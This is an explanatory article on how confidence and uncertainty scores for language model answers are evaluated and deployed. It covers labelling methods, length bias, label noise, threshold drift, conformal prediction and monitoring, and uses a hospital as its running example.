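Averaging over every threshold builds in assumptions about users. In BAS, half of the thresholds are below 0.5, and these suit only users for whom a released error is less than twice as bad as a review. Only 10% are above 0.9, but the highest thresholds can dominate the result because their penalties are so large. When a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.9999, more than half of its penalty comes from thresholds above 0.99, where an error is more than 100 times as bad as a review.

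Wu and colleagues allow other weights and prove that reporting the true probability remains the best strategy as long as every threshold gets some weight. Requiring a proper scoring rule therefore doesn't determine which weights to use. They scored DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o with two sets of weights that emphasize high thresholds. The models' ranking stayed the same on all three tests, but the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on MedQA grew from 0.06 to 0.13.

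A hospital that knows roughly how bad a released error is compared with a review can average net benefit over only the thresholds it might use. If a released error is as bad as 5 to 20 reviews, those thresholds run from 0.80 to 0.95, and the average net benefit is 0.62 for System A, 0.08 for System B and 0.20 for System D. The full BAS values of 0.77, 0.63 and 0.67 greatly understate how much the three systems would differ for this hospital.

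## How much do the scores depend on who decides what counts as correct?

The calculations for Systems A to D assumed that 900 of the 1,000 answers were correct. In a real test, that count depends on the labelling method, and so do AUROC, ECE, the Brier score and net benefit. A different method can change which confidence score looks best, even if the model's answers and confidence stay the same.

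### How answers get their labels

Few researchers mark answers by hand. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found human labels in only 6. Of the 67, 26 used a language model as judge, 19 used word overlap, 14 used exact or near-exact matching, and 11 used a smaller model to measure similarity of meaning; some used more than one method. Only 14 of the 61 papers without human labels checked their automatic labels against human ones.

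Word overlap is more lenient than exact matching, but it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For the vial question, with "100 mg" as the reference, "The vial contains 100 mg of the drug" has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40. The answer "10 mg" is wrong by a factor of ten but has an F1 of 0.50, so any cut-off that accepts the correct sentence also accepts this error.

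An entailment model checks whether one text supports another, so it can accept a paraphrase. A language model acting as judge reads the question, the reference and the answer, then labels the answer right or wrong. The verdict can change with the prompt, the choice of judge or a second run.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with human judgment in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Four people marked each of 450 answers that a Qwen model gave to factual questions. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

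| Labelling method | Kappa with each of the four people |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| AlignScore, a model trained to check whether texts agree | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| ROUGE-L recall of 1 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.5 | 0 |
| The people with one another | 0.83 to 0.86 |

Several earlier studies had used an F1 cut-off of 0.5. Here the model answered in full sentences, while reference answers in such tests are often one or two words long. If an answer of n words contains a one-word reference, its F1 is 2/(n + 1), so any answer longer than three words falls below 0.5. No other single cut-off works everywhere either. On TriviaQA, a cut-off of 0.1 matched human judgments much better than 0.3 did (a kappa of about 0.44 against 0.08), but on SimpleQA 0.3 matched them better (about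 0.42 against 0.11).

Human labels can also be wrong. Santilli and colleagues told their four annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. That makes the labels more consistent, but if the reference is wrong, all four will mark a true answer wrong.

### When length affects both the confidence and the label

Labelling errors distort the scores most when they depend on something that also affects confidence. For example, the product of token probabilities, used as a confidence score, shrinks as answers get longer, and ROUGE-L F1, used to label correctness, also tends to be lower for long answers. Confidence can therefore appear to predict correctness when the two measures are related only through answer length.

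Suppose a model gives 200 short answers and 200 long ones, and half of each are correct. Its confidence is 0.9 for every short answer and 0.6 for every long one, so the confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose a word-overlap rule grades every short answer accurately but marks 80 of the 100 correct long answers as wrong.

| | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong |
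|---|---|---|
| Short answers, confidence 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Long answers, confidence 0.6 | 20 | 180 |

When each "correct" answer is paired with each "wrong" one, the "correct" answer has higher confidence in 18,000 of the 33,600 pairs and the two tie in 13,600, which gives a measured AUROC of 0.74. If the 80 mistakes had been spread equally across short and long answers, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

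Santilli and colleagues found this effect when they tested eight kinds of confidence score with four models and four sets of questions. Answer length had a rank correlation of −0.9 with the product of token probabilities, and of −0.5 to −0.7 with ROUGE-L F1 labels, depending on the cut-off. Length alone, included as a baseline, performed comparably to real confidence scores under most of the word-overlap and similarity rules, but it ranked last when a language model labelled the answers.

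The product of token probabilities and a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels both benefited from the shared bias. The probe's scores had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, compared with 0 for a probe trained on a judge's labels. The first probe had apparently learned to recognize short answers, which would improve its results on a test that used similar labels.

The judge was among the least affected methods because its labels had almost no correlation with length and it made few errors of any kind. Independence from length is not enough to make a method reliable. ROUGE-L recall is also independent of length, but it would give full marks to "100 mg or 4 mg" because that response contains the reference answer.

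Judges can share other biases with a confidence score. If one model both judges the answers and supplies the confidence, it may mark a false answer correct and also give it high confidence. A judge might also be more likely to accept answers written in a confident style, which would make stated confidence score better. Santilli and colleagues raise both possibilities without testing them, and recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones before using it on a new task.

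### Random errors and rare mistakes

Labelling errors that are unrelated to confidence pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. The derivation by Santilli and colleagues then simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

System A gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and has a true AUROC of 0.883. If the labeller mislabels a random 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, it marks 180 answers wrong, of which 90 are actually correct. The measured AUROC falls to 0.69.

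*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p, where p is the chance that a label is wrong. It predicts a measured AUROC of 0.81 for System A. The formula holds when correct and wrong answers are equally common, but it understates the drop in AUROC when wrong answers are rare. For the hospital with 10 wrong answers in 1,000, mislabelling 2% of answers would reduce the measured AUROC from 0.883 to 0.63.

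Random errors in judging correctness usually don't change the expected order of the scores, because they shrink every score's advantage over guessing by the same proportion. The highest AUROCs therefore fall the most, and the differences between scores become smaller and harder to detect.

Ilia and Aziz argue that labelling errors most distort the evaluation of the best confidence scores. They used human labels for 300 questions to rank seven scores on four small models, then repeated the ranking with automatic labels. For a Qwen model on TriviaQA, the score ranked first with human labels fell to an average rank of 6.3 with the worst automatic labels, and the score ranked last rose to 1.3.

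Some of this fall in rank is unavoidable, since a score that starts in first place can only move down. But random errors would not explain one pattern in the results. In three of the twelve pairings of model and question set, the best score was the probability of the answer's own tokens, with or without an adjustment for length, and its average rank stayed between 1.2 and 2.1 with the worst labels. In the other nine, the best score was of another kind, and its average rank fell to between 4.4 and 6.4. A plausible cause is bias shared by the scores and the labels. Santilli and colleagues suggest, for example, that unusual wording could lower both token probabilities and overlap with the reference answer. Each pairing had only 100 questions, so the individual ranks are uncertain.

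Researchers can also make their own method look better by choosing which labels to use. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the labelling rule that made each of 14 scores look best. The product of token probabilities ranked in the top three in 38% of cases when labels were averaged over several judges, and in 69% under the rule most favourable to it. For answer length, another of the scores, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

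Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating AUROC separately with each of several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With four judges, this roughly halved the variation due to the choice of judge. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges make, so it doesn't replace a comparison with human labels.

### When one answer contains many claims

A discharge summary may contain thirty statements, one of them false. A grader who gives the whole summary a single label has to mark it either right or wrong.

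Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, avoid this dependence by using questions whose long answers end in a result a program can check. They collected 685,000 long responses to science and maths questions and graded each by its final number or its verdict on a multiple-choice option. Of the four methods compared, basing confidence on how often repeated runs reached the same result gave the best calibration. Most models' stated confidence had little relation to their accuracy.

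A method that multiplies the confidence of every token in a response failed because the responses were long. Even at 0.99 per token, the product over 500 tokens is about 0.007.

These labels are reliable for the final result but don't cover the explanation, so a response that reaches the right number through a false statement counts as correct. That may be acceptable in an exam, but not if a patient acts on the explanation. Müller and colleagues leave confidence in individual claims to future work.

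*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) includes a task where a language model splits each long response into claims and a judge checks them against Wikipedia. Each response gets an F1 score that combines precision, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by a quota of 32. For AUROC, a response counts as an error if its F1 is below 0.5.

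This rule rewards the number of claims as well as their accuracy. A response with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.31, so its F1 is 0.48 and it counts as an error. A response with 32 claims, half of them unsupported, has an F1 of exactly 0.50 and does not count as an error. The rule may suit an encyclopedia article, but a hospital would prefer the first response.

In another of their tasks, human annotators had marked every passage that the source documents did not support, and a response counted as wrong if it contained even one. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, the error rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of responses and 85% in the longest fifth. Response length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 confidence scores.

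Length is a real sign of error here because longer responses contain more claims that could be false. If each claim had an independent 3% chance of being false, 26% of responses with 10 claims would contain an error, compared with 84% of those with 60. Among responses of similar length, the AUROC of length fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. A high AUROC on this task may therefore mean only that a score identifies long responses, which would not help a doctor find the false statement in one.

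Agnimo and colleagues also replaced the judge with one from another model family. On long responses, the new judge found fewer errors, but the confidence scores compared almost the same way because both judges ranked the responses similarly by quality. ECE would change more, since it depends on how many answers the judge accepts.

### When a question has several right answers

If someone asks a model to name a drug that lowers blood pressure, ten runs might produce ten different drugs, all correct. Semantic entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten runs, even though the model has learned the subject well. Researchers call this spread aleatoric, or data, uncertainty, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

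*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduces 2,042 questions that each require several answers, such as who the judges on a television programme are. On general knowledge, the AUROC of the highest token probability was 0.82 for Llama 3 8B when questions had one answer and 0.70 when they had several. For a Qwen model, it fell from 0.73 to 0.65. But the effect depended on the score. The AUROC of the entropy of the first token's probabilities stayed at 0.69 for a Mistral model. Agreement between repeated responses remained useful across models and tasks. The single-answer and multiple-answer sets contained different questions, so some of the differences may have other causes.

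*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a model may settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently. The models' uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions they got wrong. For example, a user who asks for "the dose" without giving the patient's age might get the adult dose every time. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore proposes measuring ambiguity from the question's possible meanings instead of the spread of answers.

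*Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make clear medical exam questions vague, for example by removing clinical details. Accuracy fell across the models tested. Some of these errors may be labelling problems, because without the missing details the original answer may no longer be the only reasonable one. Liu and colleagues also trained a probe to detect vague questions from a model's activations, so that the system could ask for clarification before answering. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.48%.

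Ambiguity labels are open to dispute. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors, but its method needs labelled training examples. A common source is AmbigQA, a set of questions that people have sorted into ambiguous and unambiguous. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) calls those labels "rather subjective". Answers to ambiguous questions are also harder to mark. When Ilia and Aziz had two people mark the same model's answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions.

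### Is there any ground truth?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these problems undermine the field's whole method of testing. They say most confidence scores measure whether a model is consistent with itself. Nobody can observe how uncertain the model ought to be, so researchers test whether uncertainty predicts errors. But for open-ended text, the correctness labels come from word overlap or another model, so researchers are using one unstable measure to check another.

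The scores also disagree about which questions are most uncertain. In a set of science questions, semantic entropy and a True/False check were each used to select the most uncertain 10%. Only 8% of the questions in either selection were in both, compared with about 5% for two random selections. Without trustworthy labels, there is no way to tell which selection is better.

The first part of their argument is weaker than it seems, because measuring calibration requires a reliable record of what happened, not the true uncertainty of each case. Forecasters can't observe the true probability of rain on a particular day either, but they can check whether it rained on 80% of the days they gave an 80% chance. The serious difficulty is deciding which answers to label correct, and that depends on how the model is used.

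| Use | What settles whether the model was right | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, or code with tests | A program | Tests may miss faults |
| Probability that a borrower will default | The repayment record | Refused applicants have no record |
| Probability that a patient will need intensive care | What happens to the patient | Treatment may prevent the event |
| Summary of a medical record | A comparison with the record, claim by claim | Whether an omission matters |
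| Advice on treatment or legal strategy | Mostly expert opinion | What would have happened otherwise |

For loan defaults and intensive care, the label comes from what later happens to the borrower or patient, so neither length bias nor a judge's preferences can affect it. This allows a direct test of outcome AUROC and calibration. But the record is incomplete if decisions affect what gets recorded. A bank that lends only to applicants with low predicted risk never learns whether the others would have repaid. A hospital that acts on a warning may prevent the event, making the warning look false.

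Later events rarely show whether advice was correct. A patient who recovers might have recovered without the recommended drug, and lawyers can disagree about an argument long after a case ends. Even a label such as "needed emergency care" may be based on experts' opinions instead of an event.

In reply to a similar objection, Chen and colleagues argue that many individual claims still have definite answers. For example, a cited case either exists or does not. They want researchers to test scores first on code and maths, then to break longer texts into claims and check these against databases and other outside sources. They also favour classifiers trained on correctness labels, but such training can build the labeller's bias into the confidence score, as happened with the probe that learned to recognize short answers.

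When expert opinion is the only way to judge correctness, disagreement between experts limits what a test can establish. If two doctors disagree about 5% of a model's answers, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their labels can't confirm that the model's error rate is 1%. A hospital would first have to resolve or exclude the disputed answers, which are likely to include the cases where it most needs a reliable confidence score.

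## Do thresholds and guarantees hold after deployment?

Even labels that everyone accepts cover only the answers that one version of a model gave to the test questions with one prompt. Suppose a hospital uses such labels to set System A's threshold at 0.90. At that threshold, the system releases 800 of the 1,000 test answers, and 20 of those are wrong. Once staff start using the system, the questions, the prompt and the model can all change.

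### How a fixed threshold fails

Suppose an intensive care unit adopts System A and asks harder questions, so that 400 of its 1,000 answers are wrong instead of 100. The scores separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as before, so the threshold still releases 86.7% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Test questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers released | 780 of 900 | 520 of 600 |
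| Wrong answers released | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 |
| Error rate among released answers | 2.5% | 13.3% |
| AUROC | 0.883 | 0.883 |

The error rate above the threshold is now more than five times as high, although AUROC has not changed. Answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 76% of the time. If releasing one error is as bad as having to do 10 reviews, the 80 errors and 400 reviews are equivalent to 1,200 reviews, so the unit would do better to review everything.

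A threshold can also fail when the questions stay the same but the scores change. Suppose the provider updates the model, and answers that used to get 0.70 now get 0.92. The ranking and the AUROC don't change, but the hospital releases 950 answers instead of 800, including 65 errors instead of 20. A new prompt or an earlier conversation could also change the scores, since an answer's token probabilities depend on the text before it. Adding retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt, changes that text and probably also how often the model is right.

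### Nineteen scores outside the usual test

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 uncertainty scores under four conditions that most evaluations leave out: thresholds chosen on other questions, altered prompts, long answers, and several scores for the same answer. The scores came from token probabilities, internal activations, agreement between samples, and the model's assessment of its own answer. The two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, are small by current standards.

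For the threshold test, the researchers used 500 labelled answers to find the threshold that would catch a chosen share of the wrong answers, then applied it to 1,000 other answers. If a threshold meant to catch 80% of errors catches 65%, the gap is 0.15. They averaged this gap over all targets from 0% to 100%. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, with thresholds set on other TriviaQA questions, on questions people had typed into search engines, and on school maths problems.

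| Score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From search questions | From maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| True/False check | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With 100 wrong answers for setting the threshold and 200 for testing it, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04. Most scores therefore transferred to new TriviaQA questions about as well as they could. Stated confidence transferred poorly even to these questions, probably because so many answers had the same confidence value.

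Bakman and colleagues conclude that most scores are highly sensitive to a change of questions. Their evidence is strong for maths problems but mixed for search questions. With GPT-4o-mini, 10 of the 16 scores tested had a smaller gap when the threshold was set on search questions than when it was set on TriviaQA itself. Only four of the 19 scores, including semantic entropy, kept the gap below 0.10 in every test. The largest gap, 0.395, was for a score from a small model trained on 18,000 labelled examples. Those examples included the questions used to set the threshold and questions of the kind used to test it.

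The gap can be zero even when the released answers become less safe, because it measures only the difference in the share of errors caught. In the intensive care example, the threshold catches 80% of the errors both before and after the change, but the error rate among released answers rises from 2.5% to 13.3%.

The researchers altered prompts by adding three earlier questions and answers, introducing typing errors, or telling the model to answer confidently. Earlier conversation and typing errors had little effect on how well most scores performed. The instruction to be confident weakened many of them, especially GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, while agreement between samples held up better. But the measure behind these results uses only the ranking of answers, so an earlier conversation could leave that ranking intact and still push many answers over a fixed threshold.

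Long answers needed an extra step, because most of the scores apply to a single short answer. The best approach was to split the text into claims, write a question for each claim and have the model answer it afresh. For the claim that a patient takes 100 mg a day, the question might be "What is the patient's daily dose?" If the new answer disagreed with the claim, the claim got a high uncertainty. Otherwise it got the uncertainty of the new answer. Averaging over five questions per claim improved the scores further, but they still worked less well than on short answers.

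Combining all the scores improved the ranking in some cases, on a measure where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. A simple average of the scores, after putting them on a common scale, reached 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, compared with 0.77 for the best single score. For Llama on maths, the average reached only 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the best single score. When each score was first converted to a probability, a weighted combination fitted to 100 labelled answers equalled or beat the best single score in all four pairings of model and question set.

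### When a score stops separating right from wrong

A new threshold can correct for shifted values only if the score still contains information about correctness. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the term proxy failure for cases where it doesn't. Most scores measure some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as how widely its token probabilities spread, and use it as a proxy for correctness. The paper proves that

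|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(I / (2a(1 − a)))

where a is accuracy and I is the mutual information between the score and the correctness label, or how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the label. If half of the answers are right and I is 0.001 in natural-log units, AUROC must lie between 0.455 and 0.545.

The researchers also construct a case in which entropy contains almost no information about correctness. The model chooses between a right and a wrong answer at one step, perhaps "100" or "10" for the vial, and every other step is routine, so both answers have the same entropy. This proves that proxy failure can happen, and their experiments address how often it does.

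One study tested ten scores on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, science questions (SciQ) and questions about obscure people and things (PopQA). For Qwen-3-4B, the product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 on TriviaQA, 0.701 on SciQ and 0.330 on PopQA. The True/False check had AUROCs of 0.631, 0.514 and 0.839 on the same datasets, so its best result was on PopQA, where token probability did worst.

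An AUROC of 0.514 means the confidence score is nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. At 0.330, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, so a hospital that released the most confident answers would do worse than one that released answers at random. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.670.

The proposed repair, Truth AnChoring (TAC), trains a small neural network on labelled answers to convert a raw score into a probability of being right. Unlike temperature scaling or isotonic regression, it can reverse the order of the scores. On PopQA, it raised the AUROC of Qwen's token-probability score from 0.330 to 0.691, while reversal alone would have given 0.670. A score based on Gemma-2-9B's internal activations rose from 0.175 to 0.822, while reversal alone would have given 0.825. When a score's AUROC was already above 0.5, TAC usually changed it very little.

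Calibration improved much more. Averaged over the ten scores for Ministral-3-8B, ECE fell from 0.271 to 0.096 on TriviaQA, from 0.331 to 0.065 on SciQ and from 0.353 to 0.138 on PopQA. Some of this improvement was easy because several raw scores, such as entropy, are not probabilities.

Eight labelled answers were enough to achieve 70% of the improvement in ECE on both TriviaQA and SciQ, but they did not reliably improve the ranking of answers. Average AUROC fell by 0.074 on TriviaQA and rose by 0.020 on SciQ. With 128 labels, average AUROC was 0.010 lower than at the start on TriviaQA, 0.049 higher on SciQ and almost unchanged on PopQA. A few labels can correct overall confidence, but a hospital can't rely on them to identify which answers to trust.

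The tests with faulty labels show why ECE is a poor way to judge such repairs. When Srey and colleagues corrupted half of the training labels for TriviaQA, ECE improved by 0.228, more than the 0.175 improvement with clean labels. On SciQ, the same corruption lowered AUROC by 0.147. A network that has learned nothing can output about 0.5 for every answer, which is well calibrated if the model is right about half the time.

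TAC also depends on the questions used to train it. On PopQA, ECE was 0.138 when the training labels came from PopQA, 0.167 when they came from SciQ and 0.260 when they came from TriviaQA.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't require calibrated confidence. Instead of a single answer, the system returns a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a multiple-choice question, the procedure has four steps:

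1. Collect n labelled questions that played no part in training the model.
2. For each, compute a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

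With 99 labelled questions and α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.25. For options with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, it would return the first two.

The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, because the score of its right option is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the set contains the right option. The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. A poor model can also meet the guarantee, but its sets will be large and may contain every option.

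Papers on this method use "coverage" to mean the share of sets that contain the right answer. We call this "set coverage" below to avoid confusion with the share of questions answered.

Conformal risk control replaces the missed answer with other kinds of loss. As *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains, it limits the expected value of a bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold moves. For the hospital, the loss could be 1 for a released error and 0 otherwise. The procedure goes through the thresholds and picks the lowest one at which

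(released errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

holds there and at every higher threshold. With a limit of 3%, System A's top two groups pass, at 21/1,001 or 2.1%, while adding the third gives 66/1,001, or 6.6%. The hospital releases the top two groups.

This limit applies to released errors as a share of all questions. If a system releases 100 of 1,000 answers and 29 are wrong, it meets a limit of 3%, since (29 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is just under 3%, even though 29% of the answers users see are wrong. Limiting the error rate among released answers requires a different method because that rate can rise or fall as the threshold rises. One option is to calculate an upper confidence bound on the rate at each threshold and accept only thresholds where the bound is below the limit. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) distinguishes guarantees about the expected loss from those that hold with high probability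 over the choice of labelled set.

High-probability guarantees need many labels. Even with no errors, it takes 59 released answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Both kinds of guarantee also assume the labels are correct, so if the judge accepts wrong answers, the threshold will be too lenient. The title of *Certified Against Which Oracle?* refers to this problem in systems that turn questions into database queries, where the label comes from running the query.

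No method can meet an error limit below the model's own error rate without withholding answers. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and at most a share α of released answers may be wrong, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers, even if every withheld answer is wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies this to finding names in text. With a limit of 10%, a model with an error rate of 24% must withhold at least 15.6% of its output, and one with a rate of 42% at least 35.6%. For System A and a limit of 1%, the minimum is 9%, but the hospital has to withhold half because the system's ranking is imperfect.

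### A guarantee on the average

A guarantee on the overall error rate, like good average calibration, can hide differences between groups. If 80% of the questions are about adults and 20% are about children, an overall error rate of 5% can mean 2% for adults and 17% for children (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%).

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among released answers, with 95% confidence. The paper tests three small models on 1,172 science exam questions.

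| Model | Error rate, all answers | Single threshold: error rate (share answered) | Group thresholds: error rate (share answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 7.0% (85%) | 1.8% (48%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.7% (70%) | 2.0% (48%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 5.4% (29%) | 2.5% (8%) |

With a separate threshold for each group, Qwen answered 37 percentage points fewer questions than with a single threshold, and its error rate was far below the 10% allowed. The extra caution can be useful when the mix of groups changes. Salem and colleagues report that after a moderate change, the error rate under the single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. But they mainly grouped questions by the model's own confidence, counting the least confident third as hard. A hospital concerned about children would need enough labelled questions about children to set a threshold for that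 group.

Even without any change in the mix, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of random splits, above the 5% allowed. The researchers attribute this to the small labelled set of about 586 questions. Picking the loosest of 100 thresholds probably contributed, because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will look acceptable by chance. The measured error rates also have sampling error.

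### What happens when new cases differ

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models by applying the cut-off from one exam subject to another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had set coverage well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell short of the target on more than half.

Their remedy needs new questions but no labels for them. A classifier learns to distinguish old questions from new ones, and the labelled questions that look most like the new ones get more weight in setting the cut-off. This raised the median set coverage for every model but made the sets moderately larger. The method works if similar questions produce similar scores. It can't detect that a model has become worse at the same questions, because the questions haven't changed.

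Set coverage can drop sharply even when the model and the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models with a target coverage of 0.90, changing only the temperature and the numerical precision used to store the model, which operators reduce to save memory. In the next table, the system always runs at a temperature of 0.5 and low precision, while the cut-off was set under either those same settings or one of eleven other combinations.

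| Question set | Cut-off from same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

The example with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 shows why. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the probabilities more extreme, and the second option falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The cut-off requires at least 0.25, so the set now contains only the first option. The first option still ranks highest, so the model's accuracy hasn't changed, but the set now misses the right answer whenever that is the second option.

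On a fourth dataset, commands for mobile phones, the average effect was only a few percentage points. Some changes of settings raised set coverage above the target, and the researchers found no rule for predicting whether a change would raise or lower it. Using the most cautious cut-off from all twelve combinations restored set coverage in nearly every case, but it produced larger sets and worked only for settings tested in advance. A provider's update can change the model as well as its settings, so a hospital has even less reason to expect an old cut-off to work after an update.

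For long answers, a conformal filter deletes doubtful claims instead of returning a set of possible answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on biographies, maths problems and search questions, always giving the model reference material. The filter splits each labelled response into claims and scores them. For each response, it finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims, then takes a high quantile of these thresholds as the cut-off. With a 90% target, a new response should have at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering.

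An empty response meets this target because it contains nothing false. At strict targets, the filters removed most of the true claims and often left nothing. The researchers therefore also count the responses that keep at least one claim and check whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question.

The guarantee failed when the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the new ones from a smaller model, especially on maths. It also failed when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including the same proportion of false claims in the labelled data brought the results back to the target, but left many more responses empty. The scores did not separate these false claims from true ones, so a stricter cut-off had to remove both.

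### Monitoring after release

A hospital can detect these failures only if it keeps collecting labels, and the labels it gets from ordinary use are a biased sample. Reviewers label the answers that the threshold withholds, but the hospital learns of errors in released answers only when someone notices and reports them, so the actual number of errors may be higher than the number reported.

With System A, reviewers see 200 of every 1,000 answers and find 80 wrong. If the questions get harder, as in the intensive care example, the review queue doubles to 400 and the share of wrong answers in it rises from 40% to 80%, which the hospital would notice. If instead a new dosing guideline makes 60 of the confidently released answers wrong, errors among the 800 released answers rise from 20 to 80, or from 2.5% to 10%, but the review queue looks the same.

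The hospital can catch this by also checking a random sample of released answers. If it checks 200 of the 800 and raises an alarm when at least 10 are wrong, it has about a 3% chance of a false alarm at an error rate of 2.5% and a better than 99% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. This doubles the number of answers staff have to check. With a smaller sample, staff would check fewer answers but take longer to detect the same change.

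Pooling these labels without weighting them would overstate the error rate. In normal use, the review queue contains 80 errors and the sample about 5, which makes 85 errors in 400 labelled answers, or 21%, while the true rate is 10%. Each sampled answer stands for four released answers, so it should count four times, both in estimating accuracy and in recalibration. The weighted count is 80 + 20 errors in 1,000 answers.

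The hospital should recheck the old threshold before relying on it with a different model version, prompt, document collection, temperature or group of users. Providers may not announce every update, so the hospital can also run a fixed set of questions regularly and compare the confidence values. Between checks, it can watch for a sudden change in the share of answers that pass the threshold, which is a warning sign it can detect without labelling answers as right or wrong. In the intensive care example, that share falls from 80% to 60%.

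If the new labels show that confidence still ranks correct answers above wrong ones, the hospital can recalibrate or move the threshold. If AUROC has fallen close to 0.5, neither will help, and the hospital should review every answer until it has a better confidence score.

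## What do the tests in medicine show?

In emergency triage, missing an emergency is worse than sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, because the patient can die. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on written descriptions of patients in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within one or two days.

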